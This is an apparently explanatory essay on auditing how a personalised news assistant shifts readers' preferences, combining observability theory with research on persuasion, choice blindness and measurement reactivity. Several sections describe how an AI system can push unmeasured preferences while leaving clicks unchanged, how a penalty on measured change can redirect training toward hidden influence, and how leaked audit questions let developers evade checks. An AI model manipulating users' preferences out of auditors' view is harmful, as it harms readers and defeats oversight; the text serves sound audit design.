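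Duality holds only partly for single targets. Montanari, Duan and Motter (2024), in *Duality between controllability and observability for target control and estimation in networks*, proved that if a target is recoverable, then inputs can steer it in the transposed system, but the converse can fail. This is because steering one component allows the others to end up anywhere, while estimating it requires making sure that the others could not have produced the same readings.

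### When nobody knows the size of the push

So far the assistant has been paused or its effect known. In a real audit the effect is the unknown, since the auditor is there to find out how hard the stories push. The assistant's equations then need two more terms:

x₁(t+1) = 0.9 x₁(t) + a x₂(t) + d₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.9 x₂(t) + d₂(t)

If the stories act only on x₂ (d₁ = 0), a push on x₂ takes two weeks to show up in the clicks, so the two-reading formula still gives x₂ for each week, a week late and with the same error as before. The delay matters for live monitoring. According to *Strong Detectability and Observers for Linear Time Varying Systems* (2021), a standard running estimator requires a further condition, due to Hautus, that recoverability alone does not guarantee.

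If the stories act on x₁, as one would expect of sensational stories, the method fails. The difference y(t+1) − 0.9 y(t) now equals a x₂(t) + d₁(t) plus noise, and the auditor cannot separate the two terms using the record. An auditor who overlooks d₁ mistakes it for a shift of d₁/a in x₂. A push of 0.05 on the liking for sensational stories looks like a shift of 0.1 in the weight on being informed when a = 0.5, and like a shift of 5 when a = 0.01. A longer record doesn't help, because for any path of x₂ there is a series of pushes, d₁(t) = −a x₂(t), that completely cancels its effect on the clicks. *A Unified Filter for Simultaneous Input and State Estimation* (2013) gives the rule that, to recover the state and the inputs together, the auditor needs at least as many readings as there are unknown numbers. One click figure a week is therefore too few to recover two unknown pushes a week.

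Engineers call the property that fails here strong observability, which means that the readings determine the state whatever the unknown inputs do. In *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability*, Darouach (2026) gives a rank test for the version that concerns a single function of the state. The test's matrix has extra columns for the unknown inputs, and without such inputs the test reduces to the one for functional observability. In one of Darouach's examples, three components of the state and a hidden input are all nonzero while both sensors read exactly zero throughout. The three components are equal along this path, so the readings still determine the difference between any two of them, but not the value of any one. Similarly, the auditor of the news assistant can still check a limit on x₁, which clicks measure directly, but can no longer check a limit on x₂.

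The condition has an equivalent form that suits adaptive software better. *Informativity of noisy data for structural properties of linear systems* (2020) notes that a discrete-time system is strongly observable exactly when it stays observable under every linear feedback rule, that is, every rule that sets the input in proportion to the state. A personalised assistant also follows a feedback rule, though rarely a linear one, because it picks stories based on what it has inferred about the reader. A reader's preferences may therefore be recoverable under one assistant but not under another that responds differently. Exact cancellation is probably rare unless a designer intends it, but near-cancellation is enough to ruin an estimate.

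### Models that are not linear

A linear equation for clicks must fail somewhere, because nobody can click on more than all of the stories. Hermann and Krener (1977), in *Nonlinear Controllability and Observability*, adapted the test to nonlinear equations. Their most practical notion is local weak observability, which roughly means that the outputs quickly distinguish each state from nearby states. The test for it measures how much the output and each of its successive rates of change, as the system moves, respond to a small change in each component of the state. These sensitivities replace the rows C, CA, CA² and so on, and the state passes if n of them are independent.

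Passing says nothing about states far apart. Hermann and Krener's example has a position x on a line and two sensors that read cos x and sin x. Every position passes, yet positions a full turn apart give the same readings forever. A political version is easy to construct. If clicks on political stories depend on the square of a reader's leaning, because partisans of both sides read more politics, then the clicks distinguish a leaning of 1 from one of 1.1. They do not distinguish 1 from −1, so an assistant that converted a reader completely would leave the clicks where they were. *Geometric Aspects of Observability of Hypergraphs* (2024) confirms that nonlinear systems have no criterion as easy as the rank test for linear ones. (The answer can also depend on the input, which is one reason to choose probes carefully.)

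The result can also differ between readers. Because the logit curve flattens, the same log is less than a fifth as sensitive for a keen reader (x = 3) as for an undecided one (x = 0). An auditor should therefore repeat the test at many starting points. Kang and colleagues used 5,000. At each one, they ran the model with every component nudged slightly up and then slightly down, and built a Gramian from the differences in the readings.

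### Whether a linear model fits a person

The usual justification for a linear model is that any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. That is plausible for a reader whose tastes drift by half a unit in twelve weeks, but much less so for someone who has a conversion. Kanwal and Tran cite models in which preferences jump from one regime to another.

Some direct evidence also comes from moods, which, like preferences, are hidden and changeable. In *Characterizing the dynamics, reactivity and controllability of moods in depression*, Malamud, Guloksuz and colleagues (2024) fitted linear state-space models to reports from over 700 people, who rated moods such as cheerfulness and sadness about ten times a day. Data simulated from the fitted models matched the average, variability and persistence of people's moods reasonably well, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.99.

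When Malamud and colleagues simulated people with known parameters and tried to recover those parameters, they recovered the main patterns of change fairly well but individual entries of A poorly, especially those that link one mood to another. The news assistant's a is this kind of entry, and everything the auditor can learn about x₂ depends on it. The auditor also has only twelve weekly click counts, while the participants gave up to sixty direct ratings of each mood.

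An auditor can often detect a wrong model from its prediction errors. The auditor predicts each week's clicks from the weeks before and compares the prediction with the actual clicks. If the model is right, the errors scatter around zero and are unrelated to one another, to the stories shown or to how keen the reader is. A long run of errors in one direction suggests a missing push or a wrong carry-over. Errors that grow among the keenest readers suggest that clicks are levelling off, and a sudden, lasting shift in the errors suggests a jump. These patterns narrow down the possible faults but don't prove which one is present, since a push of 0.1 on x₁ and a shift of 0.1/a in x₂ produce the same error in the following week.

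Clean prediction errors are weaker evidence than they look. Malamud and colleagues warn that if a model leaves out an input, the input's effects end up in the estimate of the person's internal dynamics. For example, suppose the assistant pushes just hard enough to hold a reader's liking for sensational stories at 2.0. A model fitted without the push would have a carry-over of 1.0 instead of 0.9, as if the liking didn't fade. Its predictions would be excellent, but its baseline would also stay at 2.0, so the assistant's measured influence would be zero. The mistake would show only once the push changed. In the first week without the assistant, the true liking would drop to 1.8, and the difference of 0.2 would be twice the noise in a single reading.

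## Influence that leaves no trace in what is measured

Prediction errors can reveal the assistant's influence only if it affects the reader's clicks. If the assistant changes a preference that doesn't affect them, the auditor's model keeps predicting clicks well. Control theory gives an exact condition for when such hidden influence is possible, and research on persuasion suggests that there are many opportunities to influence people this way.

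### The part that inputs reach and readings miss

The condition comes from the Kalman decomposition, which splits a state into four parts according to what inputs can change and what readings can show. It is easiest to follow if every quantity is a gap from the baseline, so that zero means no influence. A state is reachable if some series of inputs can produce it starting from zero. It is unobservable if it gives the same readings as zero, which is what the rank test looks for. Lall, in *Kalman canonical form*, starts with the directions that are both reachable and unobservable. He adds more until they cover everything reachable, then until they also cover everything unobservable, and finally adds whatever is left. This gives four lists of numbers:

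- p, reachable and unobservable
- q, reachable and observable
- r, unreachable and unobservable
- s, unreachable and observable

Frazzoli (2011), in *Minimal Realizations*, gives the equations for systems that move in steps, such as weeks. With these letters, they are

p(t+1) = A₁₁ p + A₁₂ q + A₁₃ r + A₁₄ s + B₁ u

q(t+1) = A₂₂ q + A₂₄ s + B₂ u

r(t+1) = A₃₃ r + A₃₄ s

s(t+1) = A₄₄ s

y = C₂ q + C₄ s

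The inputs change p through B₁, and p can also depend on itself and the other three parts. Neither those three parts nor the reading y depends on p, so influence on p can grow to any size without altering y.

For the news assistant with a = 0, the liking for sensational stories belongs to q and the weight on being informed belongs to p. An interest in the local football club might belong to s, if it affects clicks but no story can change it.

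Lall's own example has two components that one input pushes equally hard. The sensor measures only the one that grows at rate 1. The other grows at rate 2 and, in Lall's words, "is excited by u but is invisible in y". With a constant input of 1 for three units of time, the measured component reaches 19 and the hidden one 201. The simplest model that fits the record has one component, and it predicts every reading perfectly. An auditor who follows the usual advice to prefer the simplest model that fits will likewise get one without p.

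If the auditor knew B₁, they could calculate the gap in p from the log of stories alone. But B₁ is how strongly stories shift the hidden preference, and clicks don't help to estimate it, however many the auditor collects.

Hidden influence is not always possible. Suppose a = 0 and the assistant has only one kind of push, which adds 0.05 to x₁ whenever it adds 0.1 to x₂. Both gaps fade at the same rate, so the gap in x₂ is always twice the gap in x₁, and an auditor who knows the ratio can calculate x₂ from the clicks. Here p is empty, although x₂ is still unobservable in the ordinary sense. To influence x₂ without detection, the assistant must be able to move it without moving x₁. A second kind of story with a different ratio makes this possible, and an assistant that chooses among thousands of stories a day has many kinds available.

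### Twelve weeks of hidden pushes

The assistant described earlier adds 0.1 to x₂ every week and leaves x₁ alone. After t weeks the gap in x₂ is 1 − 0.9ᵗ. The table shows the gap and the resulting change in the click measure for three values of a.

| Week | Gap in x₂ | Clicks, a = 0 | Clicks, a = 0.01 | Clicks, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.26 |
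| 7 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.034 | 1.70 |

The assistant breaches the limit of 0.5 in week seven, and the gap would approach 1.0 if it continued indefinitely. If a were 0.5, signs of the influence would have appeared in the clicks long before the breach, but with a = 0 the clicks contain no trace of it for better statistics to detect.

With a = 0.01, x₂ is technically observable, but by week twelve the clicks have moved by only 0.034, a third of the noise in one reading. Even an auditor who knew the baseline exactly and combined all twelve readings in the best possible way would have a signal of 0.64 standard deviations, which is far too weak to judge one reader. Averaging over several hundred readers would reveal the change, but the auditor still could not tell it from a harmless direct push on x₁ of just under 0.005 a week. A formula in MIT lecture slides on hidden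 modes explains this ambiguity in a simpler setting, where each component evolves separately. Each component's contribution to the input-output record is proportional to how strongly the input excites it multiplied by how strongly the output shows it, so a strong push with a faint trace is hard to tell from a weak push with a clear one.

Influence on a measured preference can also cause a hidden change in an unmeasured one. A growing taste for sensational stories (x₁) might wear down the reader's concern for accuracy (x₂), so that x₂ loses 0.2 times x₁ each week. An assistant that holds x₁ at 0.4 above its baseline stays within the limit on x₁, but after twelve weeks x₂ is 0.57 below its own baseline. x₂ remains unobservable because it doesn't affect x₁. *Structural, dynamical and symbolic observability* gives a system with this one-way link as an example of one that is unobservable whatever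 the values of its other parameters.

### Influence without intent

A penalty on measured change can be enough to cause this, even if the developer doesn't want to deceive the auditor. Suppose the assistant fills ten slots each morning and its training rewards whatever brings readers back. One kind of story brings them back by feeding their taste for sensation. Another kind does so by making them care less about accuracy, and each slot given to it moves x₂ by 0.01 a week. Returns diminish for both kinds, so the assistant gives each five slots. The push on x₂ is then 0.05 a week, and the gap reaches 0.36 by week twelve, which is within the limit.

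The developer now adds a heavy penalty for any change in clicks. Sensational stories incur a large penalty, so training fills all ten slots with the other kind. The push on x₂ doubles to 0.1 a week and the gap reaches 0.72, which breaks a limit that the assistant had kept before the developer tried to enforce it. This can happen even if nothing in the software represents x₂, because training keeps the selections that score best. Carroll and colleagues' penalty on preference shifts carries the same risk outside a simulation, since it can act only on the shifts that a developer's estimates detect.

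The argument assumes that moving the hidden preference increases reward. If it doesn't, the pushes have no consistent direction and mostly cancel out. Random weekly pushes with a standard deviation of 0.1 would leave a typical gap of 0.22 after twelve weeks, and only about 2% of readers would be more than 0.5 from their baseline. So the danger is greatest where an unmeasured preference affects something the developer rewards.

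*Playing with the dials of belief* describes a hypothetical, well-meant change with a similar result, in which a provider makes its assistants more soothing and hopeful in political conversations. The change could dampen anger about policing more than anger about taxation, particularly in communities whose anger had been flagged as abusive in the training data. A survey of policy positions might not detect this, because people could hold the same view of policing as before and merely care less about it. Perhaps the most common reason a preference is unobservable is that nobody thought to ask about it.

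### Private views and late effects

Sometimes the answer an auditor gets doesn't depend on the person's preference. In 1987 the economist Timur Kuran introduced the term preference falsification for voicing a preference other than one's own under perceived public pressure. Kuran argued that this can make widely disliked policies look popular. As a rough model, suppose that people voice the accepted opinion until their private disagreement exceeds 1.0. An assistant could then move someone's private view from 0 to 0.9, nearly twice the news assistant's limit, without changing what they say in public. Conversely, a system that changes what people think is acceptable to say can change their answers without changing their private views.

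Measuring too soon can also miss influence. During the Second World War, Hovland and colleagues compared soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film with soldiers who had not, and found a larger difference in opinion after nine weeks than after five days. Psychologists call this delayed increase a sleeper effect. In the usual account, the message comes with a reason to discount it, such as an untrustworthy source, and the effect of that reason fades sooner than the effect of the message.

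Suppose a message adds 1.0 to an attitude and a warning subtracts 1.0. If the message's effect keeps 95% of its strength each week and the warning's effect keeps 70%, the net effect is zero on the first day and 0.62 after six weeks. An auditor who measured on the first day would find no influence.

The evidence that people behave like this is mixed. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, described the sleeper effect as "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate". Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled 72 data sets, most of them from American students, with an average delay of 18 days before the first follow-up. Among people who received a message from a credible source, agreement fell by 0.21 standard deviations over time. It rose by 0.08 among those given a reason to discount the message, but it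 rose by the same amount among people who had received no message, so on average the discounted messages kept their influence but did not gain any.

Kumkale and Albarracín did find larger increases when the message and the reason for discounting it both had a strong initial impact, when the reason came after the message, and when people were able and motivated to think about the arguments. An attentive reader who finishes a persuasive article and then sees a "disputed" label meets most of these conditions. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* argues for testing such labels over time, since a reader may later see the same article on another platform without its label. About half of the pooled data sets measured beliefs rather than attitudes, so the results are only partly about preferences. The fall of 0.21 matters as much for an audit as the sleeper effect, because a single measurement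 straight after exposure can overstate lasting influence as well as miss it.

### Influence that people do not notice

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that bears on whether users notice and report a system's influence on them. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences, in a mock-up of a Reddit discussion, on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. The others had a writing assistant based on GPT-3, which suggested a continuation whenever they paused for about a second and a half. A hidden instruction made the assistant argue to one group that social media is good for society and to another that it is bad.

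The participants then answered a survey, and 500 other people judged the opinions in the participants' sentences. Participants whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and those whose assistant criticised it were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Convenience explains part of this effect, which was largest among people who hurried. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and the effect persisted among those who spent four to six minutes on the task.

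The survey answers also shifted. In the control group, 35% said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had written with the favourable assistant. The shifts were 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. The news assistant's limit of 0.5 is in roughly the same unit, so a single task of about six minutes produced a shift about two fifths the size of that limit. The survey came at the end of the same session, so it can't show how long the shift lasts.

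Few participants noticed the slant, even though judges found that 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported its assigned side. Of the participants who agreed with that side, 10% noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. So people are least likely to complain when a system pushes them further in the direction they already lean.

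Jakesch and colleagues also asked participants whether the assistant had inspired or changed their argument. Only 34% of those who agreed with the assistant thought it had, compared with about 20% of those who did not agree. This is weaker evidence that participants were unaware of the influence than the figures on slant. A ten-point rise in one survey answer could come from a minority of participants changing their minds, in which case many who denied any influence on their opinions were right. We can't tell which individuals were wrong because each person's baseline is unknown.

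The researchers did not ask participants for their opinions before the experiment, to avoid committing them to a position. They asked afterwards what those opinions had been, and found that the assistant had shifted these recollections too, by 14% of a standard deviation. An auditor who relied on users' memories of their earlier views would therefore understate the change.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how people come to overlook the influence. They interviewed 19 participants in a new round of the task while replaying each one's writing session, and analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Because those sessions came from the original participants, the analysis is not a replication. The interviewees felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion. They judged each suggestion on its merits but had no way of judging the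 selection as a whole. One denied having been influenced because "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted one critical suggestion after another, reasoning that they weren't wrong.

Participants who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of covering that topic in their essay. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when only words they had typed themselves were counted. Some of this association may exist because the assistant continued whatever the person was already writing, and Bhat and colleagues say that their analysis is not strictly causal. But the interviews support the idea that suggestions influenced what people wrote about even when they rejected them. Two participants who disliked the assistant's suggestions argued against them, and so wrote about their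 topics anyway, an influence that a log of accepted suggestions would not show.

According to Bhat and colleagues, other experiments have found that opinionated assistants shift attitudes on a range of social issues. A larger study, *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), points to the opposite error, in which the text changes but the writer may not have. In the study, 1,501 writers each rated their agreement with a political proposition, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. An AI model then produced another paragraph from one of these responses, and the writers edited it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs on 29 dimensions without knowing which ones AI had helped write. Any systematic difference between a writer's two paragraphs is a distortion in how the text conveys the opinion. An auditor who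 inferred preferences from AI-assisted writing could mistake this distortion for a change in the person.

### Shrinking the blind spot

The direct remedy is to add a measurement that depends on the hidden preference. For the news assistant, a questionnaire item that reflects x₂ would make both preferences observable even with a = 0. If one answer has a standard error of 0.5, its 95% margin is 0.98, so the auditor would need four items with independent errors to bring the margin just below the limit of 0.5. But somebody has to suspect a preference before they can write an item for it. Twenty items, asked once, can determine at most twenty independent directions in a person's preference state. If the state has 200 dimensions, at least 180 remain undetermined.

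An auditor could cover more items by rotating them, keeping a pool of 200 hidden from the developer and asking each reader a random 20. With 10,000 readers of the assistant and 10,000 in a comparison group, each item would get about 1,000 answers from each group, and the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 0.1. That is enough to check a limit on influence over the average reader for all 200 items. The auditor would learn little about any one reader, because each would leave 180 items unanswered.

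The pool of questions has to stay secret, since a developer could train against known questions, but secrecy is hard to keep. The questions leak if the assistant delivers them or if the developer trains on the assistant's conversations. Even a developer who learns only whether each version of the assistant passed will, over many audits, keep the versions whose influence falls outside the pool.

The auditor needs to measure people at the end of the twelve weeks and again later, with a comparison group each time. If the hidden pushes stop in week twelve, the gap of 0.72 falls below 0.5 within four weeks, so a later check alone would miss the breach. The discounted message described above has a delayed effect, which an early check would miss. Without a comparison group of people who saw no message, Kumkale and Albarracín's rise of 0.08 would have looked like a sleeper effect.

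Auditors should list in their published result any preferences they could not check. For the news assistant with only a click log, they should report that they checked users' liking for sensational stories but could not check the weight users place on being informed. This disclosure shows a careless or hostile developer where influence will go unpunished, and it is incomplete because auditors can list only the directions that appear in the model. But without it, readers could mistake a pass on one preference for a pass on all of a person's preferences. Where an unchecked preference matters a great deal, the other option is to restrict what the system may do, which reduces how much it can influence people undetected.

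## Asking people, and how asking changes them

A questionnaire item that measures x₂, the weight readers put on being informed, might also change it. A reader asked to rate how much they care about accurate news may never have thought about it before, and may care more afterwards. Psychologists call this effect measurement reactivity. In the state-space model, such a question belongs in both equations, because it produces a reading and also acts on the state as an input.

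### Questions and later behaviour

Most of the evidence concerns the question-behaviour effect, a change in how often people do something after researchers ask them about it. In a typical experiment, researchers ask a random half of the participants whether they intend to exercise, then compare how much the two halves exercise. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which the question raised the share of students who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%.

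The average effect is smaller, though reviewers disagree about how much. Wood and colleagues pooled 116 tests of many kinds of behaviour. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, pooled 43 randomised trials on health, updating an earlier review of 33. The table gives the effects in standard deviations of the behaviour.

| Studies pooled | Effect of asking |
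|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues, 116 tests | 0.24 |
| Earlier health review, 33 trials | 0.09 |
| Miles and colleagues, 43 trials | 0.06 |
| Students only | 0.14 |
| Everyone else | 0.05 |
| Six trials with a preregistered protocol | −0.02 |
| The 37 other trials | 0.09 |

Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), who had worked on the earlier health review, examined the gap in a commentary with the same title as Wood and colleagues' paper. Wood and colleagues had included studies without random assignment and had not formally rated risk of bias. They had also sorted behaviours differently, for example by classing some studies under helping others rather than health. Their figure for health behaviour alone was 0.29. When Rodrigues and colleagues re-sorted their own trials in a similar way, their health figure rose from 0.09 to 0.14, so the sorting explains only part of the gap.

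Unpublished null results probably explain some of the rest. Researchers often test the effect of questions as a side comparison within a larger trial, and can leave it out of the report if they find nothing. Both health reviews showed signs of this. The six trials registered in advance found no effect on average, although their results varied a good deal. For adults who are not students, 0.05 seems a reasonable working figure, and zero is quite possible. But a particular question could have a larger effect than the average. Miles and colleagues' figure was 0.21 for physical activity, from five trials, and 0.50 for flossing, from two small ones.

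An effect of 0.06 is about an eighth of the news assistant's limit of 0.5, which an auditor could probably accept. It is nearly a third of a stricter limit of 0.2, and Wood and colleagues' 0.24 would exceed that limit before the assistant had done anything. The effects of repeated questions could also add up. If each weekly questionnaire raised x₂ by 0.06, and x₂ kept nine tenths of its value from week to week, the total would reach 0.43 by week twelve. That estimate is probably too high, since people tend to react most to the first one or two measurements.

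These experiments measure behaviour, but the limit applies to preferences. Someone who goes for a health check after a questionnaire may only have needed a reminder. One explanation of the effect is that a question reminds people of an attitude they already hold, and they then act on it more consistently. If so, the question changes g, the link between preferences and behaviour, without changing the preference state. An auditor who used the old g would then mistake the extra clicks for a change in preferences. Wood and colleagues found little support for this explanation or for the main alternatives, so it is unclear which of the two equations a question usually affects.

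### Choices that change liking, or seem to

A choice task, such as picking one of two headlines, can also change people's preferences. The classic evidence is the free-choice experiment, which the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's to fall, and the sum of the two changes is called the "spread". The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance: people feel uncomfortable about having turned down something good, and relieve the discomfort by liking it less.

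*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) showed that the design produces a spread even if nobody's preferences change. Ratings are noisy, so someone might rate two posters at 7 when their true liking is 8 for the first and 6 for the second. They will probably choose the first poster, which reveals a difference that the initial ratings missed. The best guess for their second ratings is 8 and 6, a spread of 2, even though their preferences haven't changed.

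Chen and Risen tested this with 80 students, who ranked fifteen art prints twice. Half of them chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before ranking the prints again, and their average spread was 2.20 places. The other half made the choice after the second ranking, too late to affect either ranking, and their average spread was 1.75. The difference of 0.45 has a margin of error of about 1.3, so the experiment shows that most of the apparent change can be spurious but cannot rule out a real effect. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later found that Chen and Risen's accompanying theorem is incorrect as stated, though it holds in a narrower case. The experimental result does not depend on the theorem.

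An auditor could easily make the same mistake. Suppose readers rate their interest in crime news before week one and again in week twelve, and the auditor looks only at those who clicked on many crime stories. The clicks reveal interest that the first rating missed, so these readers' ratings will tend to rise even if the assistant has had no influence. Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids this mistake, provided the auditor includes everyone regardless of what they clicked.

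Corrected experiments suggest that choosing between things does change how much people like them. Some of these experiments use choices that cannot reveal a preference, such as blind choices. Others subtract the spread in ratings that appears when the choice comes after all the ratings. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, pooled the four corrected studies they judged sound and found an effect of 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of uncorrected studies. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40 and no evidence of publication bias.

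This 0.40 can't be compared directly with a limit of 0.5, because it is measured in units of the variation in spread, while the limit is measured in units of the variation in preferences across users. The spread in Chen and Risen's experiment had a standard deviation of about three places, so an effect of 0.40 there would be about 1.2 places in a ranking of fifteen, or 0.6 for each of the two prints.

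The effect also seems to require a difficult choice. In *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021), people first chose between a lottery and an alternative that was clearly better or clearly worse, so almost everyone picked the better one. Later, they chose between the original lottery and a new one, with advantages on each side. Across eight such pairs, the 298 people who had chosen the original lotteries picked them again 6.05 times on average, and the 288 who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times. An auditor could therefore reduce reactivity by asking only easy questions, but the answers would reveal little about people's preferences.

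How long the change lasts is less clear. Lee and Holyoak (2024) found that the spread arises while people deliberate and then partly fades. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* covers a study in which students still rated holiday destinations more highly three years after choosing them. Izuma and Murayama doubt this result, because the participants made the control choices three years after the others and the researchers reported no significant difference between the two conditions at that point.

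### Answers that people never gave

People can also come to hold a view because they believe they have already expressed it. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, asked 140 people in Sweden to mark their agreement with twelve policy statements on a tablet. An experimenter then went over four of the answers with each participant. The software had secretly moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale, so someone who had opposed a policy now appeared to support it. Participants could correct any answer, but they corrected only half of the altered ones. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a change "choice blindness".

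When the participants rated the same issues again later in the session and about a week afterwards, their attitudes had shifted towards the altered answers both times. The shift was considerably larger among participants whom the experimenter had asked to explain their answers and who had therefore made up reasons for views they had not expressed. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results. People with better analytical skills corrected more of the alterations, but those with more interest in politics did not.

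Auditors should therefore be careful about reading people's answers back to them and asking for explanations, since this can change their preferences. An assistant can have the same effect by accident. Many assistants keep a profile of the user, and if the profile wrongly records that a reader prefers short, dramatic stories, the assistant may tell the reader so. Some readers will correct it, but others may accept it and come to prefer such stories if they find reasons for the preference.

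Even unaltered questionnaires affect their own results. Miles, Elbourne and colleagues (2018), in *Bias due to MEasurement Reactions In Trials to improve health (MERIT)*, cite findings that people report more anxiety when the anxiety questions come at the end of a questionnaire rather than the beginning, and more the first time they answer than on later occasions. An auditor who measured only the assistant's users, before and after, might therefore wrongly credit the assistant with calming them. People who repeatedly rate their quality of life can also change what they mean by a given score, so their scores can change even when their quality of life has not.

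Using the same question order in both groups removes the simplest of these errors. But an assistant's content can act like an earlier question. A reader who has just scrolled through ten crime headlines is in a similar position to a respondent whose questionnaire began with crime, while the comparison group hasn't had that exposure. The auditor should therefore ask on another day, away from the app, and randomize the question order within each group to see whether the difference between the groups depends on the order.

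### Interviews by language models

Language models can now interview thousands of people about what they want, with follow-up questions that a fixed questionnaire can't include. Recent studies give some reason to expect reactivity, meaning that asking people about their preferences changes those preferences. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026), people who had discussed images with an AI interviewer reported that they understood their own taste better. They may have discovered a taste they already had, or formed one during the conversation and felt equally sure of it.

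*The Interviewer's Perspective* (2026) reports that human interviewers asked an average of 5.83 follow-up questions without live AI assistance, 9.83 with one version of it and 8.72 with another. More follow-ups produce richer answers, but many of them ask people for reasons, and being asked for reasons enlarged the shifts in Strandberg and colleagues' experiments. The participants in those experiments were defending answers they had not given, so it is only a guess that defending one's own answers has a similar effect.

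Respondents' opinions of the interviewer don't help much in judging whether it influenced them. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), people who knew they were talking to a machine rated it as clear, motivating and impartial. But most people who wrote with Jakesch and colleagues' slanted assistant failed to notice the slant. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) lists the interviewer's humour, small talk, affirmation and voice among the features whose effects on respondents still need study. A good experiment would randomly assign people to an interview or to none, and vary whether the interviewer asks for reasons. A week later, everyone would face the same set of choices.

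### When reactivity cancels

A comparison group removes the effect of asking only if asking has the same effect in both groups. Suppose the auditor questions everyone before week one, and the questions raise x₂ by 0.10 by week twelve, with or without the assistant. Both group averages are then 0.10 too high, but the difference between them is still correct. The questions may, however, change how people respond to the assistant. A reader who has just told a researcher that accuracy matters may notice when the assistant's stories are thin, and resist its influence. Comparing the groups does not remove this interaction between asking and exposure, because it occurs only in the group that uses the assistant.

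The Solomon four-group design can detect the effect of asking. The auditor randomly assigns people either to the assistant or to a comparison group, which gets a random selection of stories. Separately, the auditor randomly assigns them to answer an early questionnaire or not. Everyone answers a questionnaire in week twelve. These averages for x₂ are invented and are in the usual units.

| | Asked before week one | Not asked before week one | Effect of asking |
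|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | −0.25 | −0.60 | +0.35 |
| Comparison | +0.10 | 0.00 | +0.10 |
| Effect of the assistant | −0.35 | −0.60 | +0.25 |

Among people who answered the early questionnaire, the assistant lowered x₂ by 0.35, within the limit of 0.5. Among the others it lowered x₂ by 0.60, which breaches the limit. Only the second figure matters, since ordinary users never fill in the questionnaire. The difference, 0.25, is the interaction. An auditor who had questioned everyone before week one would have passed the assistant, and an auditor who ran all four groups but averaged the two columns would also have passed it, with a figure of 0.475.

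The drawback is that a Solomon design needs many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.25 standard deviations, the auditor needs about 500 people in each group, or 2,000 in all. Detecting a plain difference of the same size between two groups takes about 500 in all. This is partly why Solomon designs are rare. The 2018 MERIT paper mentions a systematic review that found ten, but too few of them were good enough to settle whether early questions bias trials.

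Interactions may be more common with adaptive software than with medical treatments. Suppose a question raises a reader's liking for some kind of story by 0.06. In the comparison group, this increase shrinks by 10% a week, to 0.02 by week twelve. In the other group, a personalised assistant responds to the extra clicks by offering more of those stories. If this adds back 15% of the current increase each week, the increase grows by 5% a week and reaches 0.11 by week twelve. The question has the same initial effect in both groups, and the assistant's response to that effect creates the interaction.

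Reactivity can also fail to cancel out if the questions resemble the treatment. McCambridge and Kypri (2011), in *Can Simply Answering Research Questions Change Behaviour?*, reviewed trials of brief counselling for heavy drinkers. People who had answered detailed questions about their drinking later reported drinking about 14 grams less alcohol a week than people who had not, though the confidence interval just included zero. They may have drunk less or only reported less. The counselling starts with such questions, so a control group that answers them gets part of the treatment, and the trial underestimates the treatment's effect. If a news assistant asks its readers what matters to them, its questions would overlap with an auditor's questionnaire in the same way. The assistant's questions are part of the exposure, so any change they cause should count towards the limit.

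### Asking each person less

The MERIT project, commissioned by two British health-research funders, used several reviews, a survey of experts and a workshop to turn this evidence into fourteen recommendations. French, Miles and colleagues (2021) present them in *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*. They think the bias is often small enough to ignore, and they reserve the Solomon design for trials with several warning signs, such as self-reported outcomes, repeated measurement, strong social norms about the right answer, and showing people their own results. An audit that repeatedly asks readers how much they care about being informed has at least three of these signs.

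French and colleagues' basic rule is to measure every group with the same questions at the same times. They add that measuring as little as possible is usually safest. In a large enough trial, the auditor can skip the early questionnaire and rely on random assignment to make the groups alike, but this makes the estimate less precise. If people's early and late answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the early ones roughly halves the number of people required. Without the early questionnaire, the auditor also can't set separate limits for readers with different initial views, unless older records, such as clicks from before the trial, reveal those views.

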